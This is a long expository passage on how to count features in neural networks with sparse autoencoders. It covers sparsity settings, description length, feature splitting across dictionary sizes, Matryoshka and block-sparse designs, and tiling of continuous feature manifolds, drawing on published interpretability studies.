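Mixing features reduces the error of an SAE that can't turn on enough latents. If two features often occur together, a latent for one can include a little of the other and so reconstruct part of both. If they rarely occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a trace of "not Harry Potter".

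They analysed a small case with two features, A and B, and a limit of one active latent. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. With one latent for A and one for B, the SAE misses one of the two whenever they occur together, so the average squared error is 0.4. Changing the A latent into an equal blend of A and B halves the error. Keeping the A latent and changing the other into a latent for "A and B" removes the error, which is the "blue square" solution again.

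In the test with 50 features and an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Training therefore moves the SAE away from the correct features. Researchers often compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, and this comparison would also favor the trained SAE over the correct dictionary.

To find the right L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs with a range of values and measuring the average overlap between decoder directions:

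$$c_{dec} = \text{average of } |\cos(W^{dec}_i, W^{dec}_j)| \text{ over all pairs of latents}$$

Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so the overlap should be lowest near the right L0. In the artificial data, it was lowest at an L0 of 11. The measure also gives the intended answer for the coloured shapes. The six latents have no overlap, while the nine have an average overlap of 0.25, because half of their pairs share a colour or a shape and have a cosine of 0.5.

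Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then tried the measure on SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on two small open-weight language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that value were also best at detecting labelled properties of text from a few latents. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests they are too sparse.

The GPT-2 SAE that Leask and colleagues decomposed had an L0 of about 42. Excessive sparsity may therefore have caused some of its combinations, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test GPT-2. Similarly, in Peng and colleagues' own SAEs, a case of feature splitting disappeared once they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents.

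Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure more for ruling out bad L0 values than for finding the exact one. For one layer of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. They suspected that at an L0 of 750 some latents were firing too often and others not often enough, in which case no single L0 is right for the whole dictionary. The measure also counts overlap as a sign of mixing, so it could be misleading if related features have similar directions in the network.

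The best L0 also depends on the dictionary size. For SAEs with only 25 latents, trained on the data with 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on an input on average. Researchers can use the measure to tune L0 for a given dictionary size, but they have to choose the size some other way.

### Charging for the dictionary

One reply to the coloured-shapes example is that the nine-latent code is sparser only because it uses a longer dictionary, and the penalty ignores the dictionary's length. The principle of minimum description length takes that length into account. If we want to send someone a set of activation vectors in as few bits as possible, we can send the decoder once, and then for each vector send which latents are active and how strongly. By this principle, the best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits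 in total.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this principle to SAEs. They give a rough upper limit on the cost of each vector:

$$L0 \times (B + \log_2 D)$$

Here *B* is the number of bits needed to encode one strength and *D* is the dictionary size. Identifying an active latent takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so this term grows with the dictionary.

Describing an activation vector with a GPT-2 SAE that has 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength takes 1,405 bits. Sending the vector's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens needs about 2,000 bits by the same formula. (The paper gives 13,993, which comes from multiplying *B* and $\log_2 D$ instead of adding them.) The SAE needs the fewest bits, but it is the only one of the three that loses information, since it explains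 93% of the variance.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, holding the reconstruction error constant. The SAE with the shortest description length had latents that looked like pen strokes. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and narrower ones had latents for small fragments. In this case, including the dictionary in the description length gave a definite size and a sensible set of latents.

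It does not do the same for the coloured shapes. If all nine inputs are equally common, the strengths never vary and we only need to send which latents are active. The table gives the average number of bits per input for three ways of sending this.

| What we send | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| The name of each active latent | 5.17 | 3.17 |
| Whether each latent is on or off, coded separately | 5.51 | 4.53 |
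| The whole pattern of active latents, coded together | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues code each latent separately when they compare SAEs, because they want each latent to be understandable on its own. Coding the pattern as a whole uses the fact that every input has exactly one colour and one shape. The two dictionaries then have the same description length, because both describe the same nine equally likely inputs. The six-latent dictionary does not do better in any row of the table.

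We also have to send the decoder. If each direction is 768 numbers at 8 bits each, the three extra latents add 18,432 bits. With separate coding, the nine-latent dictionary saves 0.98 bits per input, so it takes fewer bits in total after about 19,000 inputs. For the objects with five attributes, the dictionary of 100,000 latents takes fewer bits than the dictionary of 50 after about 114 million inputs, far fewer than the 8 billion on which Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs. If we code the whole pattern together, however, the smaller dictionary takes fewer bits for any amount of data.

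The answer also depends on how often features occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that can each occur alone, and ask whether "A and B" should have its own latent. Suppose each is present on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, the description takes 0.94 bits per input with two latents and 0.95 with three, so the combination narrowly misses getting its own latent. If they occur together on 5% of inputs, the description needs only 0.86 bits with three latents, and the combination gets one. L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, so minimizing description length excludes some combinations that a sparsity penalty would allow.

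The researcher must also fix the precision of the numbers and the acceptable reconstruction error before using the method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it can't be used to choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal error, and changing L0 changes the error. Bricken and colleagues had tried and abandoned an early version of the same idea, a total-information measure.

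A newer approach discourages large dictionaries during training. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) tested a penalty that concentrates activity on fewer dictionary entries. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, the penalty gave better reconstructions than an L1 penalty while using fewer entries. Its effect on language models is unknown.

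A simple penalty of this kind would count each latent once, at its greatest strength on any input. For the coloured shapes, this penalty is 6 for the six-latent code and about 12.7 for the nine-latent code. But a researcher who adds it to the average L1 penalty has to choose its weight. The six-latent code has the lower total if the weight is above about 0.09, and the nine-latent code does if it is below.

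## Do features keep dividing as the dictionary grows?

Even with the right sparsity, the researcher has to choose a dictionary size, and larger dictionaries usually contain more specific latents. *A is for Absorption* gives the example of "math" splitting into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. Whether this adds to the number of features depends on how we count nested concepts. A text about group theory is also about algebra, mathematics and science, so we could count one feature or four.

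### Three ways to count a tree

Suppose science divides into mathematics and physics. Mathematics divides into algebra and geometry, physics into mechanics and optics, and algebra into group theory and linear algebra. We can count the leaves (the concepts that don't divide further), all the nodes including science, or only the concepts at one level. The last column of the table shows the totals if geometry also divides in two.

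| What we count | Total | Total if geometry divides |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 5 | 6 |
| All nodes | 9 | 11 |
| Second level (mathematics, physics) | 2 | 2 |
| Third level (algebra, geometry, mechanics, optics) | 4 | 4 |

If we count only the leaves, no feature represents a text about mathematics in general. Counting every node includes such a feature, but describes each text several times. If the five original leaves are equally common, a text has an average of 3.4 active features when we count every node and one when we count only leaves, so a sparsity penalty would favour the leaves. If we instead count the nodes at a single level, the total is stable only because we chose to ignore finer divisions.

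The total depends more on the depth of the tree than on whether we count leaves or nodes, so a definite total requires a reason to stop dividing at a particular depth. If every concept that divides has at least two parts, a tree with *n* leaves has at most $2n-1$ nodes, so the two counts differ by less than a factor of two. But ten rounds of dividing every leaf in two would turn the five leaves into 5,120.

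Peng and colleagues describe how an SAE could move between these ways of counting as it grows, even though the network stays the same. Suppose a network has directions for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and "pet" is active whenever either of the others is. An SAE with one latent for these features represents a single level, learning a mixture that fires on all pets. With two latents, it represents the leaves, learning "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn all the nodes, so they predict that general latents lost as a dictionary grows will return once it is very large.

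Even a single dictionary can contain several levels of generality. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of a general latent and a more specific one in an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on Google's text-embedding model gemini-embedding-2. One chain ran from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

### Splitting, merging and discovery

Bricken and colleagues observed splitting in latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, their SAE with 4,096 had three, and their SAE with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The researchers did not at first understand the third, which responded to base64 strings that encode readable text. Templeton and colleagues found splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a single "San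 Francisco" latent in the dictionary of about 1 million became two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million.

Larger dictionaries also contain latents for new subjects. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents close to the San Francisco latents in the two larger dictionaries. They found nothing similar in that part of the smallest dictionary, where the nearest latents seemed unrelated.

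Many latents hardly change as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models and matched latents across dictionaries by comparing their decoder directions, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus a long tail of narrow ones. This is evidence that a bigger dictionary doesn't simply divide every feature more finely. By contrast, when the researchers grouped the same data with k-means, which divides data into a chosen number of clusters, the clusters kept shrinking as their number rose.

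However, comparing latents by direction can hide a split. In Peng and colleagues' smallest SAE for the Google model, a latent for the prefix "a" fired on at least 87% of the examples with each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, a latent with a similar direction still fired on all the "ah" examples, but on only 24% of those with "ab", 34% with "ap" and 39% with "as". (This is the split that disappeared when the smaller SAEs had more active latents.) When the researchers compared latents by activity instead of direction, 60% persisted for one model and 66% for the other.

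### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to distinguish new latents from finer versions of old ones. They used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, each twice the size of the one before. For two neighbouring sizes, the method works as follows:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE.
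2. If the similarity is below 0.7, call the latent novel. If it is higher, call it a reconstruction latent, because it mostly covers something the smaller SAE already reconstructs.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one by one. On average, the reconstruction error falls and L0 rises.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to all the latents it resembles in the smaller SAE. Swap each linked group as a whole, removing the old latents and inserting the new ones. On average, this lowers both the error and L0.

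The swap in the last step is necessary because adding a reconstruction latent without removing its counterpart would make the SAE represent the same information twice.

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found 657 novel latents in the larger one. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. The 657 latents showed a similar pattern on average, and adding them all to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so the novel latents account for roughly half the improvement.

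Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain most of these novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close match.

The increase in latents combines discovery and subdivision, and we can use these numbers to estimate the share of each. The larger dictionary has 768 more latents than the smaller one, and 879 of its latents are reconstruction latents. If these represent the same information as the original 768, then 111 of the extra latents come from subdivision and 657 from discovery. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in the stitching experiments, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents are novel when a dictionary doubles in size. On the same assumption, two-thirds of the growth would then be discovery and one-third subdivision.

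The estimate depends heavily on the threshold. For the coloured shapes, the "blue square" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square", so all nine combinations count as reconstruction latents at a threshold of 0.70 and as novel at 0.71. A latent that merges three equally strong attributes has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three. Measuring the effect on the error is a useful check, since a latent that only recombines old ones should not improve the reconstruction. Leask and colleagues found that GPT-2 latents with cosine similarities below the threshold tended to improve it.

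Grouping the finer latents into families and counting the families can fail, because a fine latent doesn't always come from a single coarse one. Bricken and colleagues traced latents for technical writing through dictionaries of increasing size and found that latents merged as well as split. Leask and colleagues also found latents that resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. For the coloured shapes, a threshold of 0.70 links "blue square" to both "blue" and "square", "blue circle" to both "blue" and "circle", and so on, until all the latents are in a single family, although the network has six features.

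The GPT-2 experiments also showed no obvious size at which to stop. Reconstruction error fell each time the dictionary doubled, by 18% the first time and 6% the last, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Leask and colleagues then tested how well a single latent could detect labelled properties of text, such as the sentiment of a review. The effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied between datasets, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

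### Learning several levels at once

The nested SAEs in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* are designed to keep general latents alongside specific ones. The researchers named them after Russian nesting dolls. Their main SAE for Gemma 2 2B has five nested groups, the largest of which is the whole dictionary of 65,536 latents. Apart from a small term that helps revive dead latents, training minimises the sum of the five groups' reconstruction errors:

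$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2, \qquad m \in \{2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536\}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents.

The pet example shows why this favours general latents. Suppose the three directions are perpendicular and of length 1, dogs and cats are equally common, and the nested sizes are one and three. If the first latent points midway between the vectors for dogs and cats, its average squared error on its own is 0.5. If it points along the vector for dogs, the error is at least 0.75. Training therefore pushes the first latent to cover both animals, and the other two can specialise.

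On Gemma, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent to capture the first letter of a word, while a standard SAE needed three. It also had much less feature absorption (a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.49). Absorption distorts counts by leaving gaps in general latents. For example, a latent for female names might not fire on "Lily" because that name has its own latent. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, though, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%.

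Matryoshka SAEs make it easier to count all the nodes, but they do not determine how many there are, because the researchers chose the total of 65,536 latents and the sizes of the nested groups. In a test on artificial data with a known tree of features, a Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree and a standard one did not, but the researchers had given both exactly as many latents as there were features. Shi and colleagues report that in experiments on board games, where the correct features are also known, Matryoshka SAEs did not stand out from other designs.

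### Does a distinction count only if the network uses it?

The network's own computation might give us a reason to stop dividing. We could count two latents as one feature unless they affect later layers differently.

Under this rule, the latents in an idealised split clearly count as one feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) describe such a split in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* One SAE has a single latent. In the other, several latents with the same decoder direction divide up the same inputs, and each fires exactly as strongly on its share as the original did. Both SAEs therefore add the same vector on every input, and later layers get no information from that vector about which latent fired. The eleven San Francisco latents would count as one feature if they were a split of this kind.

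Other ways of comparing the latents give different answers for the same split. For example, the similarity between each new latent's activity and the original's is $\sqrt{p}$, where *p* is the new latent's share of the original's average squared strength. With eleven equal shares, this is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.7, all eleven would count as new, even though their directions are identical to the original's.

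Measuring effects on the output doesn't automatically fix this. Suvorikova and colleagues measure how similar two latents' effects are by comparing, input by input, how the output changes when each is removed. If the rest of the network is linear, the similarity is

$$s_{effect} = s_{activity} \times \cos(Jd_1, Jd_2)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the decoder directions and the matrix *J* converts them into changes in the output. Two of the eleven latents never fire together, so their activity similarity is zero. Their effect similarity is also zero, although each changes the output in the same direction when it does fire. To count them as one feature, we have to use the cosine alone.

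The base64 latents from Bricken and colleagues predict different next tokens, so they are not an idealised split of this kind. The latents for letters and digits raise the scores of mostly the same tokens, but the one for digits gives other digits much lower scores. The researchers attribute this to tokenisation. Neighbouring digits are normally part of the same token, so one token made of digits is unlikely to follow another. The distinction helps the model predict text, and the rule would keep it.

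This still doesn't tell us how many features there are. The network could have three features, one for base64 in general and one each for its letters and digits, or only the two specific ones. Both arrangements could produce the same predictions. The rule may also let features keep dividing for a very long time, since almost any narrower context changes the probabilities of the next token a little. We would have to decide how large a change matters.

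Even so, taking account of what the model uses can greatly change the count. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2024) compared a standard SAE with one trained to preserve the model's output and its activity in later layers. The standard SAE had 593 latents clustered around one direction, and the other SAE had two. Disrupting that direction after the first token of a text barely affected the output, so most of the 593 latents described variation that the model hardly used. However, SAEs trained only to preserve the output learned different latents from different random seeds.

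Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) used a more explicit cut-off in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They started with a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents and scored those in the smallest nested group by how strongly they contributed to the model's next-token loss. They kept the smallest set of latents that made up 90% of the total score, trained a new SAE around them, and repeated the process for seven rounds of training. The sets selected after the last two rounds shared 197 latents.

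This is not an estimate of how many features Gemma uses, because the scoring left out latents outside the smallest group and the researchers chose the 90% cut-off. A different cut-off could change the count considerably. For example, if there were 2,048 latents with scores proportional to one divided by their rank, a cut-off of 80% would keep about 400 of them, 90% about 900 and 99% about 1,890.

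A fixed cut-off can also miss a feature because the SAE has split it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) looks for latents with a strong role in attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. It suggests that when several latents share a role, each may be too weak to reach the cut-off. For example, if four latents share a role equally and the cut-off is half the full effect, each has only a quarter of the effect, so the count leaves out something the network uses.

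Counting features by their effects can also make the total too high. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines the effects of changing the same latent in different contexts, and argues that a latent can contribute coherently to the output without always pushing the next-token scores in the same direction. If every distinct effect counted as a feature, one such latent would count as several.

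## How many features is a continuous quantity?

Mathematics might divide into a limited number of narrower topics, but a continuous quantity such as temperature can always be divided further. A network may place the values of such a quantity along a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold. The number of features then depends on whether we count the manifold itself, the dimensions it occupies or the latents that cover it.

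### Four counts for one circle

Suppose the activation vectors for times of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, so that Sunday night runs into Monday morning. An SAE has *N* latents pointing in evenly spaced directions around the circle, and it may use only one of them at a time. The hardest points to rebuild lie halfway between two neighbouring directions, at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each. The SAE can choose the latent's strength but not its direction, so the smallest possible error at these points is

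$$\sin(\pi/N)$$

Keeping the error to at most 10% of the vector's length takes 32 latents, and keeping it to at most 1% takes 315. No finite number of latents brings the error to zero. Covering a manifold with latents that each fire on a small piece of it is called tiling.

If the SAE can use two latents at a time, three directions 120° apart are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly, because every point lies between two of them. We could also call the whole circle one feature with two coordinates.

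| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| One active latent, error of at most 1% | 315 |
| One active latent, error of at most 10% | 32 |
| Two active latents, no error | 3 |
| One feature with two coordinates | 1 |

The number of tiles grows much faster for manifolds of higher intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to give a position on the manifold. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, and the surface of a ball has 2. If the intrinsic dimension is *D*, a tile of radius $\varepsilon$ covers an area or volume proportional to $\varepsilon^D$, so the number of tiles grows as $\varepsilon^{-D}$. For the surface of a ball, an error of 10% takes at least about 400 latents, and 1% takes at least 40,000. In six dimensions, every tenfold reduction in error multiplies the number of tiles by a million.

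Allowing two active latents doesn't remove the incentive to tile if the SAE has an L1 penalty. When two neighbouring latents rebuild each point exactly, their strengths add up to an average of

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N}$$

This is 1.65 for 3 latents, 1.27 for 4, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. It never reaches 1, so adding latents always lowers the penalty, but the reductions soon become tiny. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on a circle and saw the same pattern. As the number of latents rose, each fired on a smaller arc and the total loss fell slightly. The SAEs used dozens of latents on the circle before the loss levelled off.

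### When is a curve a single feature?

Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the linear representation hypothesis had combined two separate claims. The first is that each feature is a single direction. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that the vectors of features present together add up, and a feature present more strongly has a longer vector in the same direction. Olah thought the second claim was the important one, and it allows features with several dimensions.

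Each point on the circle then defines a ray from the origin. Every point on the Tuesday ray represents Tuesday with a different strength, so a researcher looking for "Tuesday" will find a direction, as with any ordinary feature. But no ray is special, and Olah noted that if we counted each one as a feature, there would be infinitely many.

Olah suggested two considerations for deciding between one feature and many. If the network represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a single continuous feature. The other consideration is whether the manifold has a privileged basis, meaning a few one-dimensional features that describe it especially naturally. For example, if later layers read the seven days separately, it might make sense to count seven features even though intermediate points exist.

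Real models show some evidence of continuity. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied a middle layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found a circle for days of the week, a helix for years and a bowl-shaped surface for colours. When they moved an activation vector in small steps from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's answer probabilities changed smoothly.

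Blending two separate features could also shift the probabilities gradually, so smooth changes are weaker evidence than they seem. The midnight test is stricter because it measures where the model itself puts an intermediate value. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope, and they leave open whether real representations meet the mathematical definition.

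Even a clear circle may not have a definite number of dimensions. Neighbouring points on a circle have nearly parallel vectors, which makes them hard for later layers to distinguish. Olah suspected that networks bend such curves through extra dimensions to separate the points. Apparent noise around the circle could therefore be part of the representation.

### How tiling can crowd out other features

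An SAE that uses many latents on a common manifold has fewer left for rare features, and there may be a great many rare features. Olah pointed out that an SAE with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops there. Each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, so the model might have a hundred times as many features as the SAE, nearly all of them rare.

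Michaud and colleagues modelled how an ideal SAE would divide *N* latents between features. They assumed that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space. The total loss is then a sum with one term per feature:

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature *i* is present, $n_i$ is the number of latents the SAE gives it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss that remains on those inputs.

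If every feature is simply on or off, one latent is enough for each and a second adds nothing. The best SAE gives one latent to each of the *N* most common features, so the number of latents equals the number of features found. With manifolds, the loss may instead fall gradually. The model assumes that frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, and that the loss on each feature does too:

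$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) = n^{-\beta}$$

A high $\alpha$ means that frequency drops quickly from common features to rare ones. A low $\beta$ means that a manifold can go on absorbing latents for a long time. The number of features found follows in four steps:

1. At the best division, the last latent given to each feature must save the same amount of loss, or moving a latent would help. This amount is $p_i\,\beta\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$.
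2. It follows that $n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = (1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$.
3. The SAE finds features in order of frequency, down to the one that gets about one latent. The rank of that feature is the number found, $M_{found}$.
4. If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma > 1$, and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ stays finite however many features there are. The most common features therefore keep a fixed share of all the latents, $n_i$ is proportional to $N i^{-\gamma}$, and it falls to one when

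$$M_{found} \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If $\beta > \alpha$, the most common features take a shrinking share of the latents as the dictionary grows, and $M_{found}$ rises in proportion to *N*. If $\beta < \alpha$, $M_{found}$ rises more slowly. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, it grows as $N^{0.7}$, so multiplying the number of latents by ten multiplies the number of features found by only five.

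One manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold, left all the others on or off, and set $\alpha$ to 0.5. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. We can check this by requiring the last latent on the manifold to save as much as a latent for a new feature:

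$$\beta\, n^{-(1+\beta)} = M_{found}^{-1.5}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, this gives 2.9 million features, and the other 97 million latents tile the manifold. Counting latents would overestimate the number of features by a factor of more than 30.

### Do real manifolds absorb that many latents?

The answer depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every vector has the same length. For the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and $\beta$ was about 0.05 for those with six to eight dimensions. But when the lengths varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The SAE probably used one latent for each end of each axis, which would be four for a circle.

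A likely reason is that varying lengths make it hard for a latent to fire only near its own direction. A vector of length 2 at 60° to the latent's direction has the same dot product with that direction as a vector of length 1 pointing along it, so no threshold makes the latent fire on the short vector but not the long one. Michaud and colleagues think varying lengths are more realistic, because features are present to different degrees, and call this probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause runaway tiling.

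They also tried to estimate $\alpha$ from SAEs for Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents by how often each one fired, and found that frequency fell roughly as rank to the power −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in another. They took this to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, well above the $\beta$ of hollow spheres. However, the exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so a slope of −0.74 would make $\alpha$ equal to −0.26. That is below any positive $\beta$, which would be the harmless case. The measurement is weak evidence either way, because tiling would change how often latents fire.

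Comparing decoder directions is a more direct check, because latents that finely tile a low-dimensional manifold should have close neighbours. If 26 latents are evenly spaced on a circle, each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the next. In some of the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour closer than that. In the one SAE they examined further, all these neighbours were dead, so they weren't tiling anything. An SAE for InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, had many more close pairs, but some may have been duplicates.

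These results make very fine tiling of simple curves unlikely in the Gemma SAEs. They don't rule out coarser tiling, or tiling of higher-dimensional manifolds, where neighbours can be further apart. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have the runaway problem.

### Curvature and the error that remains

When features lie on curved manifolds, reconstruction error can look nearly flat even though the dictionary is far from fine enough, so a plateau does not show that every feature has a latent. With one active latent per point, the squared error from tiling a manifold with $N$ latents falls as $N^{-2/D}$, where $D$ is the manifold's intrinsic dimension. Doubling the number of latents therefore cuts the error by 75% for a circle but by only 13% when $D = 10$.

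In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they measured how quickly the SAEs' error fell as dictionary size grew, and separately estimated the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the layer's activation vectors. Together, dimension and curvature predicted the rate for blocks of layers left out of the fit, with an *R*² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other. A layer's position in the network predicted the rate less well.

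In the Gemma models, layers with a higher dimension also tend to be more curved. To separate the two effects, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds. Among those with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error left at the largest dictionary size, explaining 51% of the variation compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs rebuilt completely flat manifolds almost perfectly.

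So an error that has stopped falling is poor evidence that an SAE has found every feature, because curvature can also stop the error from falling. Zaher and colleagues don't know whether an infinitely large dictionary would eliminate the remaining error. They also measured the shape of each layer's activations as a whole, which is weak evidence of how many separate manifolds the layer contains.

### How SAEs divide up real manifolds

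Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents rebuilds every point, and the group is no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. In shattering, different latents represent different pieces. In dilution, many latents represent overlapping pieces, and no small group can rebuild the whole manifold. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where much of this research took place, illustrates dilution with temperature. One latent fires for cold weather at one end of the manifold, another for extreme heat at the other, and neither covers the whole scale.

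When Bhalla and colleagues raised the number of active latents on artificial data, the same manifolds went through all three regimes. Compact capture was best at around four active latents. The L0 setting therefore affects how many latents represent a continuous quantity, just as it does for combinations of ordinary features.

SAEs of five designs, most with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, showed dilution when trained on Llama's activations. For each manifold, latents were added one at a time, each chosen because it improved the reconstruction most. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that the manifold occupied.

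Some of the latents for years fired every ten years, on a particular last digit, and others carried information about the decade, so the latents didn't simply divide the helix into consecutive stretches. In principle, about 30 such latents could distinguish the 199 years tested, with ten for the last digit and about twenty for the decade, while one latent per year would take 199. So the choice between describing the parts of a concept and naming every combination also arises within a single curve.

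One could try to count the manifolds by grouping the latents and counting the groups. Grouping by direction works badly because latents on different parts of a manifold may point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with the Ising model, borrowed from physics, which estimates whether each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. They found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement uncertainty in science. They consider the method a workaround because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

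### Replacing directions with blocks

A block-sparse featurizer is a variant of the SAE whose basic unit can be a whole manifold. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced each latent with a block of *b* directions, and rebuilt activation vectors as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g\ \mathrm{active}} z_g D_g$$

Here $D_g$ contains the directions of block *g*, and $z_g$ is a vector of *b* numbers giving a position within the block. In two of the three designs, only the *k* blocks with the longest $z_g$ stay active. The limit applies to the number of blocks, so moving around a circle inside a block doesn't require more active blocks.

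Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so reconstruction error can't determine the best block size. Fel and colleagues used description length instead. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 64 are active. Identifying the active ones takes about 664 bits. If the same latents form 8,192 blocks of four, identifying 16 active blocks takes about 164 bits. But larger blocks also have more coordinates to encode, and beyond some size these add more bits than the grouping saves. For DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the shortest descriptions came from blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

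This gives a reasonably stable average feature size for DINOv3. It doesn't give the number of features, because the researchers set the number of blocks themselves.

The clearest case is curve detection in InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had found neurons in this network that each detect curves at particular orientations, and SAEs had found more detectors for the orientations in between. When Fel and colleagues trained a block-sparse featurizer on the network, a single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. They concluded that the many separate latents were "an artifact of the featurizer". On this view, the curve detectors that Elhage and colleagues used as an example of a feature are parts of one larger feature.

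But the curve-detecting neurons are part of InceptionV1 itself, and they also divide the circle by orientation. If later layers use these neurons separately, the neurons could be a privileged basis in Olah's sense, and counting them one by one would be reasonable. A single block can rebuild the whole family, but this doesn't show how the network uses the family.

The curve block also shows that dimensions are hard to count. Orientation is a single number, and a flat circle could represent it in two dimensions, but the block's activity traced a curve that also circled in two other planes, twice in one and three times in the other for each full turn of the input. The three planes held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, so the feature has two dimensions if we accept 59% of the variance, four if we want 77% and six if we want 89%.

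### Can ordinary features form a circle?

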